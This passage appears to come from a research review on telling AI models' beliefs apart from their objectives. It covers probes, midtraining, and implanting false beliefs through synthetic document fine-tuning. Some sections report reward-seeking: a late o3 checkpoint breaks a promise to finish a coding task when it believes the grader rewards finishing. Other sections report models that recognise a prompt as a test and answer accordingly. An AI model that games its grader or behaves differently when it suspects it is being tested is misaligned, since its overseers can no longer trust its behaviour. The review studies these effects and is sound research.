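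where the second condition keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Suppose the parts inspector also tracks whether North or South supplied each part. One belief gives 0.3 to a faulty North part, 0.2 to a faulty South part, 0.1 to a sound North part and 0.4 to a sound South part. Another gives 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. Both put the chance of a fault at 0.5, so an inspector rewarded only for identifying faults expects the same reward under either, although the first puts the chance that North supplied the part at 0.4 and the second at 0.2.

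For the fifth step, the researchers measured three things relative to the original network: how well a probe could read the ignored part, how much the network's choices depended on it, and how much of the variation in the activations it accounted for. They measured this dependence by comparing the network's choices after pairs of streams with the same task symbols but different nuisance symbols.

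They call the ignored part *erased* if the probe can no longer read it, *rerouted* if the probe can read it but the choices no longer depend on it, and *rescaled* if it is still readable and used but accounts for less of the variation. The table gives results for transformers in the main world, with separate values for the component that helps predict the next symbol and the one that matters only for later symbols. A value of 1 means no change.

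| Post-training | Readable: next symbol | Readable: later symbols only | Used in choices | Share of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with an anchor | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 | Rescaled |
| Reward without an anchor | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 | Rerouted |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 | Rerouted |
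| Supervised fine-tuning, ten times longer, with weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 | Later-symbol component erased |

An *anchor* is a penalty for departing from the original network's choices. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy after a history $h$ is

$$\pi^*(a\mid h)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)\,e^{q(h,a)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original policy and $q$ the expected reward. When two symbols have the same expected reward, the exponential multiplies both by the same amount, so the ratio between their probabilities stays as it was. If the original network preferred one to the other by 3 to 1 because of its belief about the nuisance variable, the retrained network should too. Supervised fine-tuning lacks this protection because the network copies labels whose author ignored the nuisance variable.

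The new objective also affected predictions, which it was not meant to change. After supervised fine-tuning, swapping nuisance symbols affected the network's choices at 0.15 of the original strength and its next-symbol predictions at 0.56. With anchored reinforcement learning, both effects stayed near 0.8 of their original strength.

These measurements would miss one kind of leakage. The retrained networks stored the belief along rotated directions, where the original probe failed, so Li and colleagues fitted a new probe to each network. If retraining had made a network exaggerate every change in its belief by the same factor, the new probe would have corrected for it. The readability columns therefore show whether a belief survived, but its value may have changed.

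### Why a penalised probe misses a smaller signal

A tester can easily mistake the fall in the share of variation for lost information. Li and colleagues demonstrated this on a constructed set of belief vectors rather than a trained network. They multiplied the component that does not affect the reward by 0.03 and adjusted the readout to compensate. An ordinary least-squares probe still read the component with an $R^2$ of 0.954, where 1 is a perfect reading. A ridge probe, which penalizes large weights, had an $R^2$ of only 0.139.

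To undo the shrinkage, a probe has to multiply the component by about 33. Least squares doesn't penalize large weights, but the ridge penalty grows with the square of the weight, so it becomes about 1,100 times as large. If the penalty coefficient equals 1% of the component's original variance, a ridge probe would give the component 99% of the correct weight before the shrinkage but only 8% afterwards, even though the shrinkage removed no information.

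Trained networks followed the same pattern. In 172 runs, the ignored part's share of the variation fell below a tenth of its original value. In 153 of those runs, an unpenalised probe could still read the ignored part at least 90% as well as before.

Even so, the shrinkage makes it slower to change the objective again later. The researchers froze the networks and trained a new linear readout to use the nuisance variable. This took 154 to 244 steps on the original networks and 233 to 432 after anchored training. After supervised fine-tuning, the readout had not reached its target within 2,000 steps. Similarly, an inspector retrained to ignore suppliers might retain information about who made each part, yet learn slowly if it were then trained to rank suppliers.

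### Separable and entangled worlds

In the main world, the task and nuisance variables are *separable*, meaning each changes and produces its symbols independently of the other. An agent can therefore track the task variable without knowing anything about the nuisance variable. In an *entangled* world, a symbol's meaning depends on both variables, so an agent needs some knowledge of the nuisance variable to track the task variable.

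For example, suppose the alarm goes off for North's parts only when they are faulty, and for South's only when they are sound. Before using the sensor, an inspector with a belief of 0.5 in a fault has no use for the supplier's name. If the alarm then goes off, an inspector that remembers the supplier can be certain that a part from North is faulty or that a part from South is sound. An inspector that has forgotten the supplier still has a belief of 0.5. The inspector therefore needs to remember the supplier to earn the reward, even though the reward doesn't depend directly on the supplier.

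This requirement is strictest for a recurrent network, which carries a summary forward and has no access to earlier symbols. After supervised fine-tuning in the separable world, such a network's later predictions used the component that matters only for later symbols at just 0.01 of the original level, although a probe could still read about half of it. In the entangled world, the network's later predictions still used the ignored part of the belief at 0.75 to 1.13 of the original level under every objective. The requirement is looser for a transformer, which can recompute a belief from the earlier symbols when needed.

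How much a new objective changes a belief therefore depends partly on the environment. A tester who used only separable worlds could easily overestimate how much retraining discards.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They used probes to read the beliefs that three pairs of Qwen models, before and after post-training, formed about an unfamiliar stream of symbols. Post-training changed the best $R^2$ for the full belief by at most 0.05. When the researchers retrained two of the base models themselves, the anchor again preserved preferences between equally rewarded letters. Without the anchor, those preferences became ten to twenty times stronger, whereas the small transformers in the separable world had settled on one symbol regardless of the history. The experiments used artificial streams and models of at most 4 billion parameters, so the size of either effect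 in ordinary post-training is unknown.

### Beliefs learned from reactions

Training on behaviour can also add a belief that nobody stated. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained separate versions of ten open-weight models on sets of about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set came from a character who believed they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or who believed the opposite of one of these. The reactions almost never named the belief.

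The researchers then tested the models with a questionnaire written by clinicians, which offered six replies to each situation, one for each belief. On kinds of question the training had not covered, such as why an event happened, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training.

The change extended to factual questions. Versions trained on the "incapable" reactions answered "I don't know" 6.8 to 15.8 points more often than versions trained on the "capable" ones. When "I don't know" wasn't an option, both got about the same number of questions right, so the training hadn't removed the knowledge.

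It is less certain whether the training added a belief or an aim. A model may decline to answer because it believes it is probably wrong or because it gives more weight to avoiding errors. The models' confidence depended on whether the trained belief was negative or positive, not on which belief it was, so it is weak evidence of a specific belief about competence. Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses, which partly reflects a general preference for certain replies. When they subtracted how strongly Llama-3.1-8B favoured each reply after a neutral opening, the shift fell from more than 20 points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. To distinguish a belief from an aim, a tester could vary the stated penalty for wrong answers and compare the points at which the two versions stop answering with the probabilities they report.

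### A taught motivation that depends on later training

Some developers hope to settle a model's motivations early through *midtraining*, which is further training on documents between pretraining and training on specific tasks. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules that never mentions cost. Others read about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 example assignments in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same assignment.

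The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion parameters, followed the motivation from its documents when the two conflicted.

| Motivation in the documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% of examples favour the other motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Minimise cost | 92% | 46% |

Replacing 164 examples was enough to outweigh 190 million tokens of midtraining. But in conversation, the charter-trained model's answers showed about as much knowledge of the rules as before, and still expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit. The objective behind its choices had changed while its knowledge had not, as a tester would expect if the two were separate. Its description of its objective had not changed either, so a tester who only asked about its objective would have missed the change.

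The training method also mattered. With a smaller model, Gemma-4-26B, and ambiguous assignments throughout, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the increase was 8%, and the model mostly chose the cheaper crew. When the model did write out its reasoning, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting the charter word for word, but then picked the cheaper crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Most conditions used only one training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

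### Training on the wrong observations

The reverse test changes what a model knows about the world and leaves its objective alone. Some developers train agents to predict what they will observe after each action, on the theory that better predictions lead to better choices. To test this, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on observations from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The first was rewarded for predicting the true next observation, the second for matching an observation from a different moment, and the third at random, by coin flip. All three were then given the same tasks, with a list of permitted actions.

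| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random reward | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched observations lowered prediction accuracy by about 30 points compared with training on true ones, but it lowered the rate of success in one attempt by less than 3 points. When the agents had to write actions without a list, those trained on true observations did worse than the other two groups. Most of the benefit of training evidently came from something other than knowledge of the environment. For instance, all three kinds of training made the agents consider more alternatives and repeat themselves less.

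The agent may not use these predictions when it acts, so the result doesn't show that its pursuit of its goal is separate from its world model. An agent that ignores a belief will pass any test of whether its goal survives a change to that belief. In one case, an agent trained on mismatched observations wrote that heating an apple in the microwave wouldn't work, tried it anyway and succeeded.

The mismatched observations also didn't teach the agent any particular falsehood, so they don't predict how it should now act. A more informative test would teach the agent that microwaves cool food and fridges heat it. An agent that uses its world model and keeps its objective should then take the apple to the fridge when asked to heat it.

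### Implanting a chosen belief

Synthetic document fine-tuning can install a specific falsehood of this kind. The tester has a language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and similar documents that treat the falsehood as true, then trains the target model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) compared this method with prompting and with direct edits to the weights. Only fine-tuning on the documents produced beliefs that carried over to related questions, withstood challenges and resembled genuine knowledge inside the network. A Llama model rated many of the documents as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

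In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this method to identify a model's objective. A model whose objective is to do what its developers intend behaves just like one whose objective is a high score, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets of documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise.

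They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The change in belief had a much larger effect late in the run, as we would expect if training had made the model care more about the grader's approval.

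This interpretation assumes that the documents changed only beliefs. Both sets reduced promise-breaking in the early checkpoint, and the researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. Comparing the two copies removes any effect that both sets share. It wouldn't remove a preference that only one set taught. For example, reading that graders reward honesty might make a model value honesty for its own sake. Documents about other authorities, such as users and developers, provide a partial check. On coding tasks, the models' response to these documents changed comparatively little over the run, while their response to documents about graders grew.

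### What prompts and weight changes can establish

Højmark and colleagues changed the weights rather than rely on a prompt because a model may disbelieve an implausible statement about its grader, or recognise the statement as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for such disbelief inside Qwen3-8B with a method that translates activations in the middle of the network into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained none. They appeared far less in a model trained on documents about that fact. When the original model did go along with a false fact, it almost always mentioned that the fact came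 from the prompt. A correct choice after a prompt therefore shows that the model can reason from a supposition, but not that its beliefs have changed. It is still useful for testing whether the model combines beliefs and costs properly.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried to get the benefits of both methods. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, and before each document they put its fact in a marked part of the prompt. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that treated the fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. When challenged, the model gave up these beliefs more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact gave up theirs.

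Prompts can also change more than the tester intends. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that after ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions and 40.6% of its actions. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 24.9% and 40.0%. Many of these positions concern values, so the results don't separate beliefs from objectives, but they do show that a long conversation can change a model's statements and actions by different amounts.

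Changing the weights avoids some of these problems because the prompt contains no sentence for the model to doubt or quote. But it can damage other beliefs. After training on documents about a single false fact, the models that Sutradhar and Roger tested were worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. The version that took its facts from the prompt kept most of this ability.

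A tester could use each method for the component it suits. Two copies of the inspector would read documents that put the fault rate at 20% or 60%, and the prompt would then set the cost of a missed fault at 3 or 20. After silence from the 80% sensor, the correct answers are:

| Fault rate in the documents | Cost in the prompt | Reported probability of a fault | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | about 0.06 | Keep |
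| 20% | 20 | about 0.06 | Discard |
| 60% | 3 | about 0.27 | Discard |
| 60% | 20 | about 0.27 | Discard |

If the reported probability changes with the cost, the objective is affecting the belief. The effect runs the other way, from belief to objective, if the documents change how much a copy would pay to remove a part that is certainly faulty.
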